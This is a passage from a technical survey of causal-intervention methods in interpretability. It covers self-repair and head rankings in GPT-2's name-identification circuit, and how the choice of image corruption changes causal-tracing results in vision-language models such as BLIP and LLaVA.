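Normalisation accounts for part of it. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the factor falls to S′ and all the remaining contributions grow. If the right answer has logit l and the head contributed d, and its replacement contributes nothing, then

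change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · l − (S/S′) · d.

With invented values of l = 15, d = 0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2 per cent change in the factor offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30 per cent of a head's contribution on average, but regard this as a rough figure.

They traced another part of the compensation to small sets of neurons. In Llama-7B, the most active compensating neuron among the 11,008 in the last MLP offset at least a tenth of one head's contribution in over 40 per cent of the cases they examined. Different prompts involved different neurons, so there may be no fixed set of backup parts.

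Layers can also cancel part of each other's output when nothing has been removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that adjacent layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The correction changed in strength with the previous layer's output. In these models, removing a layer probably also removes some of the next layer's correction, which would make the removed layer look less important than it is. GPT-2 does not show this pattern, so it cannot explain GPT-2's backup heads.

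A more speculative explanation is that many heads can do the same task, and the first to do it removes the signal that it still needs doing. Rushing and Nanda found support for this when the backup name movers began to copy names after receiving the residual stream that the name movers normally read. However, induction and previous-token heads did not seem to have substitutes, which is evidence against this explanation.

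### Restoring and removing rank the heads differently

Self-repair makes a head's effect depend on the state of the rest of the model. The interaction defined earlier, the total indirect effect minus the pure indirect effect, measures this dependence. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured it for all 144 heads on 1,000 sentences, each paired with a corrupted version containing unrelated names. The table shows seven of the heads, with effects in logit difference and ranks from most helpful to most harmful.

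| Head | Group | Pure indirect (restoring) | Interaction | Total indirect (removing) | Rank by restoring | Rank by removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H10 | backup | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
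| L4H11 | previous-token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| L10H7 | negative | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Restoring L9H9 alone has a very large effect because this head directly raises the logit of "Mary". Removing it hurts performance only slightly because the rest of the model compensates. Removing L9H6, another name mover, even improves the average logit difference.

Restoring activations from the original sentence misses the heads that detect the repeated name. The corrupted sentence contains neither Mary nor John, so the name movers can't copy "Mary" even with a perfect signal about which position to avoid. The signal matters only when the rest of the model is processing the original sentence, so these heads' effects consist almost entirely of interaction.

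The top 26 heads ranked by the effect of removing them would include all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads, but not the name mover L9H6. The top 26 ranked by the effect of restoring them would include all three name movers but only one of those nine heads. Together the two lists include 23 of the 26 heads in the circuit. The other three, the two negative name movers and L11H2, all work against the right answer. Ranking by the absolute size of the restoring effect would put these three in the top seven.

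### What makes the interaction large

Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive the formula given earlier for the interaction, aᵀHb, by comparing the four runs. Let z be the residual stream in the corrupted run at the point where the head adds its output. Let a be the change in that output between the corrupted and the clean run, b the change in the rest of the stream, and Ψ the function that the later layers compute. Define

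g(s, t) = Ψ(z + s·a + t·b).

The corrupted run is g(0,0), restoring is g(1,0), removing is g(0,1) and the clean run is g(1,1). Therefore

interaction = [g(1,1) − g(0,1)] − [g(1,0) − g(0,0)].

Each bracket is the change in g as s goes from 0 to 1, so it equals the integral of the slope ∂g/∂s. The difference between the brackets shows how much that slope changes as t goes from 0 to 1, which is a second integral:

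interaction = ∫∫ ∂²g/∂s∂t ds dt = aᵀHb.

H is the average matrix of second derivatives between the four runs. The size of the interaction is therefore at most |a| · |b| times the greatest curvature in that region. The proof requires Ψ to be smooth, and the softmax, normalisation and activation functions in GPT-2 are smooth. In an experiment on six heads, gradually moving a head's state from its clean to its corrupted value increased the interaction roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

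The choice of corrupted sentence therefore affects how closely the two rankings agree. In GPT-2 small, their rank correlation was 0.919 when the corruption only swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was 0.15. Swapping the names makes the rankings agree more closely but, as noted earlier, hides the heads that detect repetition.

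The problem can also go unnoticed in benchmarks. Some tests of circuit-finding methods use small transformers compiled from known algorithms, so the correct circuit is known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction in 99 of 129 such models. The compiler stores each variable in separate directions, and most operations read variables whose effects add. A method could therefore do well on these models and still fail on GPT-2.

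### Groups of components

Removing several components together adds further interactions. For two components A and B,

cost of removing both = cost of removing A + cost of removing B + group interaction of A and B.

If either can do the job alone, removing one costs nothing and removing both costs everything, so the group interaction is positive. If B only passes on what A provides, removing A makes B useless, and the group interaction is negative. (For a component and everything outside it, this quantity is the earlier interaction with its sign reversed.)

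Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the general rule that removing a set lowers the model's output by the sum of the members' total indirect effects plus a group interaction for every subset of two or more. Each group interaction is a sum of model outputs with alternating signs, one output for every way of removing none, some or all of the group. When all these terms are added, each output with only part of the set removed cancels because it appears equally often with a plus and a minus sign. This leaves only the outputs of the intact model and the model without the whole set. The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million group interactions, so measuring every one is impractical.

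Interactions between pairs of heads are feasible to measure. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head had negative group interactions, as expected if the S-inhibition heads pass on information from the others. The strongest was −0.503, between L8H6 and L5H5.

The backup heads did not all respond alike when the three name movers were removed. The total indirect effect of L10H2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and that of L11H2 from −0.36 to 0.24, but three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers (L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0) had about the same effect as before. The negative name mover L10H7 changed more than any backup head, from −1.25 to 0.27. Much of the model's resilience may therefore come from L10H7 no longer lowering the model's preference for the right answer. Wang and colleagues measured the heads' direct paths to the answer, while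 these figures include every path, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

In the largest group comparison, removing only the 26 heads in the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, more than the 3.68 from removing all 144 heads. Removing the other 118 with the circuit intact lowered it by 1.44, so those heads normally help. Once the circuit is gone, they push the model towards the wrong name, and removing them too raises the logit difference by 1.08. The pattern held in 860 of the 1,000 sentence pairs.

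### Patching a direction instead of a head

As an earlier example showed, patching a single direction within a state can change the answer through a route that is inactive on ordinary inputs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* reports a case in the task with Mary and John. An optimiser found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the order of the names, although this layer contributes almost nothing to the circuit.

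The paper uses a small network that copies its input to explain the problem. For input x, its three hidden units are (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output and the second is always zero, so the third alone produces the output.

The states for inputs 1 and 5 are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). We can patch the first state from the second along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction halfway between the first two units. The states differ by 4/√2 along v, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) to the first state and produces (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2·2 + 1 = 5, the answer for input 5, although the third unit still has the value 1.

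An edit to the weights can use the same kind of route. The paper shows that patching one direction is approximately equivalent to a ROME edit. This could explain why Hase and colleagues succeeded in editing facts at layers where causal tracing had found little effect.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They developed distributed alignment search, the method that found the direction. On their view, the small network computes x − x + x. The direction v carries a real copy of the input, a second direction normally cancels it, and the patch changes one without the other. Makelov et al. accept that this description is mathematically equivalent, but consider it implausible that so many MLP layers contain cancelling copies of a feature. Patching v and patching the third unit both give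 5, so a successful patch can't show which of them the network normally relies on.

Wu and colleagues also challenge the test for illusions. The test discards the part of a direction that the next matrix maps to zero, then checks whether a patch along the rest still works. For the third unit, (0, 0, 1), the discarded part is (0, −0.4, 0.8) and the rest is (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching along the rest gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the only unit that carries the input to the output.

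That calculation leaves the remaining vector shorter than length one. If we rescale it to length one, as they say the original code did, the patch gives 5 and the third unit passes. But v also passes, because the output of this small network depends on only one direction, so we can't use the network to tell whether the test works.

Their objection to the evidence from GPT-2 is stronger. In the MLP layers, patching the directions changed the answer as intended in at most 4.2 per cent of cases, while GPT-2 solved 91.6 per cent. The original paper relied mainly on changes in logit difference, which can reflect partial effects. But such a low success rate is weak evidence that the directions control the answer at all. Liu and Chen's later experiments with planted pathways are better evidence that optimised directions can succeed for the wrong reason.

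### How stable are the results?

The effects reported for the circuit are averages over many sentences, and the effect varies widely from sentence to sentence. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the restoring effect across sentences was larger than the average effect itself. With 1,000 pairs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues could still estimate the averages precisely. For example, the backup head L10H2 had a restoring effect of 0.126, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of ±0.031. With 50 pairs, the interval would be about ±0.14, too wide to distinguish the effect from zero.

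Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) and Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) for evidence that evaluations of whole circuits also change considerably with the method of removal, the choice of prompts and the sample drawn from them. Rushing and Nanda's results suggest that the method matters partly because setting a head's output to zero can change the length of the residual stream more than replacing it with the head's output from another text. In one Pythia model, zeroing a head that had raised the right answer's logit sometimes made that logit rise further. But in a GPT-2 circuit for comparing years, the group interactions between early MLPs kept the same signs whether the replacement was an average or came from a single prompt.

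Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes that researchers report a confidence interval for each score and state which inputs and interventions it averages over. For a score between 0 and 1, 738 independent trials guarantee accuracy to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, by a standard bound. Accuracy to within 0.01 takes about 18,400 trials. These numbers apply only if the number of trials is fixed in advance. Researchers who check the results repeatedly and stop when they look good need wider intervals, which Asiaee also provides.

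In tests on a digit-recognition network and on GPT-2 circuits for the name task, this approach showed that some apparent differences between methods lacked statistical support. However, it requires scores between 0 and 1, so for patching Asiaee sets any negative recovery to zero. A negative name mover would therefore score the same as a head that does nothing.

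## Picture questions in BLIP and the choice of image corruption

In the name task, the choice of corrupted sentence changed which heads looked important. There are many more ways to corrupt a picture than a sentence. Two studies of the vision-language model BLIP, which share an author, used different corruptions and got incompatible results. One added noise to the image vectors and found almost all the effects in the last layers, while the other used pairs of real pictures and found them in the early and middle layers.

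### How BLIP reads a picture

*BLIP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) adds a cross-attention block to every layer of a text encoder. When BLIP answers a question, an image encoder first turns the picture into vectors. The question then passes through the text encoder's 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11. In each layer, self-attention combines information across the words, cross-attention adds information from the same image vectors, and an MLP processes the result. A decoder then produces the answer from the text encoder's final states.

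The image encoder cuts a picture of 384 by 384 pixels into 576 squares of 16 by 16, and produces one patch vector for each square and one vector that summarises the whole picture.

### Noise on every image vector

Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapted causal tracing to BLIP. They used COCO-QA, a set of questions about photographs with one-word answers. BLIP got 80 per cent of the colour questions right but only 26 per cent of the location questions and 3 per cent of the counting questions (partly because it writes numbers as digits). They therefore traced colour questions, such as "What is the color of the animal?"

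To corrupt a picture, they multiplied all 577 image vectors by random noise with mean 1 and standard deviation ν. They then restored one token's clean state at the output of one layer and calculated the recovery score introduced earlier, using the probability of the right answer instead of the logit difference.

To choose ν, they tried values from 0.1 to 30 on 200 questions, with ten runs for each, and plotted the average recovery over all layers and tokens. Recovery fell as the noise grew and was negative at a few values. They chose 5 by eye, to avoid noise so weak that patching is trivial or so strong that no patch can restore the answer. They based this choice on recovery, the same quantity they then mapped.

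The noise is also unusual. If the description is literally correct, the same random number multiplies every vector of a picture. The corrupted vectors would then be the clean ones stretched, shrunk or reversed, and the patches would still differ from one another. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5, about 42 per cent of draws reverse the vectors and about 70 per cent at least double their length. Such a corruption would largely preserve the information about the cow's colour, but at a scale that BLIP has never processed.

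On average over the 200 questions, only the last layer of the question encoder had a large effect. In the decoder, the effects were in layers 9 to 11. Palit and colleagues suggested that BLIP might process the picture and the question independently until the last layer, or that the last layers might override earlier ones, which could still have weak effects. They did not choose between these explanations.

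The peak at the end is partly guaranteed because the decoder receives only the final states of the question encoder. Restoring all of them at once would give a recovery of exactly 1, whatever the earlier layers do. The small effect of restoring earlier states is more informative.

### Pairs of real pictures

In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) replaced the noise with a second photograph. Their method, NOTICE, pairs pictures meant to differ in one property, such as a puppy and a goat, each lying on grass. This is the visual counterpart of swapping one word for another, which had given different results from adding noise in GPT-2 XL. Each question offers both answers, as in "Is this person feeling happy or angry?"

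They built pairs from three datasets and tested BLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Dataset | What differs within a pair | BLIP accuracy | LLaVA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVO-Probes | subject, verb or object | 16.1% | 40.9% |
| MIT-States | an object's colour, shape or texture | 44.6% | 67.8% |
| Facial Expressions | emotion | 66.1% | 79.3% |

The BLIP experiments patched 500 questions per dataset, all of which BLIP had answered correctly. Its accuracy on SVO-Probes was 16 per cent, far below chance for questions with two options. The scoring required an exact match, including capital letters and verb endings, so many of the errors may be differences in form. Even so, the SVO-Probes results cover only the sixth of the questions that BLIP answered in the expected form, and it may process the others differently.

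Golovanevsky and colleagues restored the output of one MLP or attention block at one token. With picture pairs, middle-layer MLPs had large effects. When they kept the picture and replaced the answer options in the question, the effects appeared in early to middle layers. They also ran the noise method on SVO-Probes, and only the last MLP layer stood out, as in the earlier study. Since the model and the task stayed the same, this is good evidence that the choice of corruption caused the disagreement.

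The comparison of image corruptions is weaker evidence about which map is right. Golovanesky and colleagues prefer the picture pairs partly because the result agrees with studies of text-only models, where middle layers often matter. But unlike those models, BLIP's question encoder reads an image at every layer, so there is no strong reason to expect the same pattern.

### Later layers read the picture again

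BLIP's architecture suggests a reason for caution about both maps. What follows is reasoning from the architecture, which neither study tested.

Suppose a researcher restores the question's states after layer 3. Layers 4 to 11 then read the image vectors again, which are still corrupted. In the terms defined earlier, the restored states are the mediator, and these eight readings belong to the direct path, which restoration leaves at its corrupted value. The corrupted information that the later layers add can therefore offset the effect of the restored states.

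A toy calculation shows how much this could matter. The state is a single number, from 0 for no support for "brown" to 1 for full support. Each layer averages the number it receives with the image's value, which is 1 when the image is clean and 0 when it is corrupted.

| Layer restored | Later readings | Support left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.4% |
| 7 | 4 | 6.3% |
| 9 | 2 | 25% |
| 10 | 1 | 50% |
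| 11 | 0 | 100% |

The effects seem to be confined to the last few layers, although every layer receives the picture in the same way. Because the late layers receive the picture again, they could override earlier ones, which is the second explanation. A late peak is therefore not evidence for the first explanation, that BLIP doesn't use the picture until the end.

Restoring clean states could also miss an essential early layer. Suppose layer 3 locates the cow and layer 9 reads the colour at that location. If layer 3 is restored in a run with a corrupted image, layer 9 reads from the right place, but the input there is noise, so the recovery is zero. If layer 3 is corrupted in a clean run, layer 9 reads from the wrong place and the model loses the answer. The heads that detect repeated names in GPT-2 showed this pattern. Both studies of BLIP only restored clean states, so they could not have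 detected such a layer.

The later layers' repeated reading of the image cannot by itself explain why the two studies disagree. Those layers also reread the image when the corrupted picture shows a goat, yet restoring earlier layers still had an effect. The explanation has to include what the later layers read. A goat on grass produces image vectors of ordinary size, some of which still describe the grass, whereas vectors multiplied by noise may be so large that they overwhelm the restored state.

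One way to test this would be to weaken the noise until it lowers the probability of "puppy" as much as the goat does, and see whether the early effects return. Another would be to follow LocoGen and give the clean picture to a few of BLIP's layers and the corrupted one to the rest. Restoring one cross-attention block, as NOTICE does, comes close to this for a single layer and token. Palit and colleagues suggested restoring clean information at several points but did not try it.

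### Noise in newer models

If noise always pushed effects towards the last layers, it should do so in other models too. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three models that place image tokens in the text sequence. The models judged whether a request was safe given a picture. The pictures came in pairs that differed only in a small region, such as a traffic light that was red in only one of them.

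The researchers added noise to all the image tokens of the unsafe picture, with a standard deviation three times that of the tokens. The corruption was weak, changing the verdict in at least one of three attempts for only 28 of the 66 pairs that the models had judged correctly. The median change in logit difference was 31 to 39 per cent of the change between the two pictures.

When noise did change the model's answer, the layers found were nearly the same as with the picture pairs. The table shows the first layer at which restoring the last token of the prompt recovered more than half of the effect.

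| Model | Layers in total | Picture pairs | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64 | 44 | 45 |
| InternVL3-8B | 28 | 18 | 19 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 26 | 24 |

Restoring the image tokens of the edited region before these layers also recovered 39 to 60 per cent of the effect of the noise on average, compared with at most 14 per cent for random regions of the same size. So early states can have clear effects under noise. In these models, later layers read the image tokens that the researcher has restored, whereas in BLIP the image vectors stay corrupted whatever the researcher does to the question. This difference fits the argument from repeated reading, but the models also differ from BLIP in size and training, and this noise was added instead of multiplied. The agreement also covers only the 62 of 198 noisy runs in which the verdict changed.

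*Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) applied standard causal tracing with noise on the image tokens and on key words of the question, and found no influential states, even with ten layers restored at once. Noise can evidently produce a late peak, a sensible map or no influential states, depending on the model and the setup.

### Pairs that differ in more than one way

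Two photographs that share a label can still differ in other ways. The puppy and the goat lie on different grass, in different light, at different distances from the camera. Golovanevsky and colleagues argue that this matters little because image encoders recognise objects against many backgrounds. But an encoder's states can still differ between backgrounds even if it recognises the object in both. If the model uses the background to answer, a patch will also carry over that information, and the result will look the same as if the model had used the animal.

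Generating the second picture avoids some of these differences. Golovanevsky and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to repaint part of a photograph, for example to move a man from sand to a chair. Stable Diffusion sometimes added flaws such as extra fingers, but the resulting maps resembled those from real pairs.

Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025), in *V-SEAM*, made more local edits. For a question such as "Is the shirt blue?", a language model proposed another colour, then one program outlined the shirt and another repainted it. The researchers inspected the results and discarded about 10 per cent because the edit had failed or changed something else. From a pool of 12,647 yes-or-no questions in the GQA dataset, they kept those that the vision-language model answered correctly for the original picture and differently after the edit.

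To measure how much each corruption changes a picture, they compared the image encoder's vectors for the original and altered versions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

| Corruption | Colour questions | Indoor objects | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local semantic edit | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Light noise | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Heavy noise | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
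| Masking | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Redrawing the whole picture | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The local edits disturb the picture least, but a good edit must also change the relevant property, which similarity doesn't measure. An edit that did nothing would score 1, and light noise scores almost as well as the local edits without changing what the picture shows. The manual inspection is better evidence of whether an edit changes only the relevant property.

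With these edits, the effects in LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B, a successor to BLIP built around a large language model, again appeared well before the last layers. Restoring image tokens mattered most in layers 0 to 5. Information about objects seemed to reach the text in about layers 5 to 10, and information about attributes and relations in layers 9 to 15. At the last position in LLaVA, which has 32 layers, attention had the most influence in layer 16 and the MLP in layer 18. The selection left out every picture whose edit did not change the model's answer, so these figures apply to cases where the picture controls the answer.

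Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues checked whether accidental changes outside the intended region affect the result. Their image editor had altered some pixels there, so they made a second version by pasting only the edited region into the original picture. The layers in the table above were the same with both versions, and the directions that separated safe from unsafe verdicts were almost identical (cosine similarity of at least 0.998). Such changes may therefore be a minor problem for small edits. The check could not reveal the effect of flaws inside the edited region, because both versions contain them.

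*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) mirrors photographs to reverse the answers to questions about left and right. Mirroring requires no image editor and keeps every object and texture, but it works only for that kind of question.

### Do the same heads turn up?

A corruption method is more useful if different studies find the same components with it. Golovanevsky and colleagues looked for "universal" heads, whose effect on the logit difference was two standard deviations above the average across tasks. They restored heads at the word for the right answer in BLIP, and at the end of the prompt in LLaVA, where the effects were much larger.

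| Model | Important when the picture is corrupted | Important for both | Important when the text is corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | L5H3 | L3H0 | L0H11 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 12 heads in layers 14 to 20 | 7 heads in layers 16 to 31 | L22H16, L29H19 |

Golovanesky and colleagues then looked at where these heads attend. In BLIP, L3H0 links a word to the patches that show the object, and for facial expressions it attends to the mouth. L5H3 usually attends away from the object. L0H11 reduces attention to outliers, which are patches that get a lot of attention but contain little information. The seven LLaVA heads that matter for both kinds of corruption do the same. The researchers conclude that cross-attention in BLIP connects words to parts of the picture, while self-attention in LLaVA does not.

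The conclusion about LLaVA seems too strong because it rests on attention maps for a few heads at one position, and other heads or positions could make the connection. Wang, Hu and Jiang studied the same LLaVA model and found that the heads that helped it answer correctly did attend to the relevant objects.

None of the LLaVA heads that they list as helpful across several kinds of question is on the NOTICE list. A difference in method may explain this. They removed each head's contribution by replacing its output with the average of the other heads in its layer, whereas NOTICE restores a head's output. In GPT-2, removing and restoring ranked the heads very differently on the same sentences.

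The NOTICE list also changed between versions. The 2024 preprint of *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* lists six LLaVA heads as important for both kinds of corruption, but only three of them remain in that group in the 2025 version. The threshold is partly responsible for this instability. If the effects followed a bell curve, about 23 of LLaVA's 1,024 heads would lie at least two standard deviations above the average in any one task, even if none of them did anything special. Requiring a head to pass in every task makes chance passes rarer, but heads near the threshold can still drop out after a small change. The evidence for the three BLIP heads is stronger because their attention patterns were mostly consistent across datasets.

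### Blur, diffusion and the object in question

In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) compared two corruptions that need no second picture. They restored one token at a time in the image encoder and measured how much of the clean result returned. The table gives the average recovery for the most influential token under blur and under a corruption based on diffusion, the process that many image generators use. The ± values are standard deviations across repeated runs.

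| Model | Diffusion | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.39 ± 0.16 | 0.44 ± 0.01 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.54 ± 0.38 | 0.80 ± 0.09 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.32 ± 0.11 | 0.51 ± 0.02 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.95 ± 0.37 | 0.64 ± 0.00 |
| InternVL | 0.39 ± 0.22 | 0.32 ± 0.01 |

LLaVA-1.5 has the most influential single token when images are corrupted with diffusion, and Qwen-2.5 does when they are blurred. The diffusion results vary so much between runs that some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, any claim based on one of these columns about how concentrated a model's visual information is needs to name the corruption.

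Some models shrink every picture to a fixed size, which removes much of any blur or noise applied to the full-size original. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) estimated that the clarity of the picture had almost no influence on the answers of three such models (regression weights of −0.01 to 0.07). When they instead applied the same blur and noise after shrinking, the weights rose to between 0.31 and 0.33.

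Kumar S and colleagues also tested whether influential tokens lie on the object the text refers to. They measured overlap as the area shared by a token's patch and a box around the object, divided by the total area the two cover. In 100 examples with CLIP, the correlation between overlap and recovery was 0.062. In the five models above, it was between −0.02 and 0.09. They conclude that a token can be influential without lying on the object.

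That is probably true, since several of the most influential tokens had no overlap. But the overlap measure exaggerates the point. A patch that lies entirely inside a box the size of 20 patches scores 1/20, or 0.05. One of their main examples of a poorly placed token has a recovery of 0.718 and an overlap of 0.049, but a patch in the middle of such an object would have about the same overlap. Checking whether each patch lies inside the box would be a fairer test.

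Editing the pixels gives a different impression. Vankadaru and DuTell used pictures that contradict expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. In 10 of 11 models, blurring the unexpected object, adding noise to it and turning it grey each reduced the preference for the correct answer more than doing the same to the rest of the picture. Turning an equal area elsewhere grey changed the preference by at most 0.13 logits.

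The two findings can both be right. Editing the pixels changes the object before the encoder processes it, whereas restoring a token tests one position inside the encoder, after attention has begun to mix information from different patches. By then, a token over the background may also carry information about the eagle. An influential token therefore shows where the encoder holds useful information at that layer, which may not be where the object appears in the picture.

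## The same question asked in words and in pictures

If an influential image token can lie outside the object in question, it is hard to say which part of a picture corresponds to a given word. Researchers have to settle this before they can pose the same task in text and as an image and compare the mediators.

### Matching words with patches

A word has a fixed embedding, and a template can keep it at the same position in every prompt. As Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi (2025) note in *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding*, a pictured object has no fixed embedding, because the vision encoder computes new vectors for each picture. The object also covers several patches, and its position can change from picture to picture.

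Suppose a picture consists of only four patches. The clean picture shows a puppy and the corrupted one a goat.

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | puppy | grass | grass | grass |
| Corrupted | grass | grass | goat | goat |

Restoring patch 1 gives the model a puppy in addition to the goat. Restoring patch 2 replaces grass with grass, and restoring patch 3 erases half the goat. In the sentences "The puppy is on the grass" and "The goat is on the grass", restoring the second word always swaps one animal for the other. An average over many pairs of pictures mixes these different changes at every position, so it partly reflects where the photographers placed their subjects. Restoring all the image tokens together avoids this, but can't show which part of the picture mattered.

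Newer models such as LLaVA-OneVision encode several crops of a picture separately, so one object can have two sets of tokens. If the model can read the object from either set, removing one may change nothing, as in the earlier example of redundancy.

Saravanan and his colleagues avoided these problems by drawing their own pictures. Each picture showed two coloured solids of fixed size in fixed places, and each solid covered 5 by 5 tokens in each of two crops. Patching worked best when it included a margin of three tokens on every side, which raised the number of patched tokens per solid from 50 to 242 across both crops. Presumably the encoder spreads information about a solid into neighbouring tokens.

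They adapted tests that Feng and Steinhardt developed for text-only models. The hypothesis is that the state for an object is the sum of two vectors, one for its content and one that acts as a label shared by things that belong together. In one example, the picture shows a green sphere and a red cube, and the text reads "The green object contains item P. The red object contains item I." To identify what the sphere contains, the model has to link the sphere to "the green object" and then to P.

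When the researchers replaced the sphere's states with those of a cone from another picture, the model linked the cone to the sphere's item. When asked about the cone, it gave that item about 46 times the probability of the other, although the cone's colour no longer matched the text. The researchers then estimated the difference between the two objects' labels from a separate set of pictures and used it to swap the labels. Accuracy fell from 100 per cent to 0 for one object and 5 for the other, while random vectors of the same length had no effect. Swapping the items' labels as well brought accuracy back to 100 and 95 per cent, so the vectors do more than damage the model. But because each object was always in one of two places, the vectors may encode location in the picture instead of an abstract label.

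### Changing the words that point at the picture

Another way to avoid the alignment problem is to keep the picture and change the question. *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* used this method after adding noise to the image tokens had revealed no influential states. For a photograph of the Space Needle and the question "Which city is this building located in?", the researchers replaced "this building" with "Taj Mahal". The model no longer needed the picture to answer, and the probability of "Seattle" fell. They then restored the original outputs of MLPs or attention blocks and measured how much of the lost probability returned.

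In LLaVA-7B, MLPs in layers 1 to 4 had large effects at the words that refer to the picture. In its text-only counterpart, which received the subject's name, the important MLPs were in layers 4 to 7. Restoring a single layer was sometimes enough in LLaVA, and restoring three gave consistent results. The text-only model needed at least five. When a question added a second condition, such as the year 2006 for a film by "this director", restoring fewer than six layers had no effect at the words for that condition. The effects for these questions also extended into the middle layers.

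The design doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that models retrieve facts earlier and use less of their stored knowledge when the subject is in a picture. LLaVA's image tokens come before the question, so their states are identical in the clean and corrupted runs. The trace can only find where the model processes the change from "Taj Mahal" to "this building". Once an early layer has encoded that the question is about the picture, every later layer can read the Space Needle from the image tokens. The fact about Seattle could therefore come from a later layer that the trace doesn't single out.

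The researchers also measured how much information the attention blocks carry from one position to another. The largest contributions from the picture to the referring words came in the first attention layer, from roughly the last 36 of the 576 image tokens. They suggest that these tokens summarise the picture. The tokens are also the bottom row and a half of the grid and the closest to the question, so their position may explain part of the pattern. Attention in layers 16 and 17 then carried information to the end of the question.

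As a test, the researchers edited an early MLP, usually in layer 2, with a formula much like the one for image generators. On about 450 questions that LLaVA had answered wrongly, the average probability of the right answer rose from 0.07 to 0.82, and to 0.76 for rephrased questions. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.5 per cent. Editing middle or late layers had a smaller but still clear effect. As with GPT-J, a successful edit is weak evidence that the layer had stored the fact.

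### Recalling facts about pictured subjects

Vision-language models often answer questions about a subject less accurately when it is shown in a picture than when it is named in text, even when they recognise it. In *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) asked questions such as "Who is the spouse of the subject in this image?" and repeated them with the person's name. They included only subjects that the model had named correctly from the picture.

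| Model | Subjects recognised | Accuracy with name | Accuracy with picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 925 | 45.3% | 27.6% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B, CLIP encoder | 844 | 37.8% | 21.6% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B, SigLIP encoder | 660 | 37.7% | 20.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 1,286 | 65.6% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,143 | 47.6% | 43.3% |

Cohen and colleagues suspected that recognising the subject takes so many layers that few remain for recalling the fact. To find out when recognition happens, they replaced all the image tokens at one layer with those from a picture of a different subject. LLaVA-1.5-7B always named the new subject when the swap was made at layer 14 or earlier, and mostly named the original subject when it was made after layer 20 of 32. Much of the information about the subject's identity therefore leaves the image tokens only in the middle layers.

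When the researchers held the image tokens at their earliest states up to layer 20, LLaVA-MORE with SigLIP could still name almost half of the subjects. If late recognition causes the gap, the gap should be smaller for these subjects. It was slightly larger, at 18.3 points compared with 17.0 for the rest. With CLIP, the corresponding gaps were 18.2 and 15.4 points.

This is weaker evidence against the explanation than it seems. The models also answered more accurately about the early group when given names, so there was more accuracy to lose. With SigLIP, the early group lost 44 per cent of its accuracy with names, compared with 50 per cent for the other group. With CLIP, the figures were 41 and 45 per cent. A frozen image token may also contain enough information to identify someone before the model has identified them, and the identification could still happen at the text positions in later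 layers.

In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) developed the explanation further. They asked each of 14 models 1,000 questions, again only about subjects the model had recognised, and 11 did worse with pictures than with names. The gap was large for LLaVA-1.5-7B (scores of 30 per cent with names and 19 with pictures), small for GPT-4o (77 and 73) and absent for Gemma-3-12B (40 and 40).

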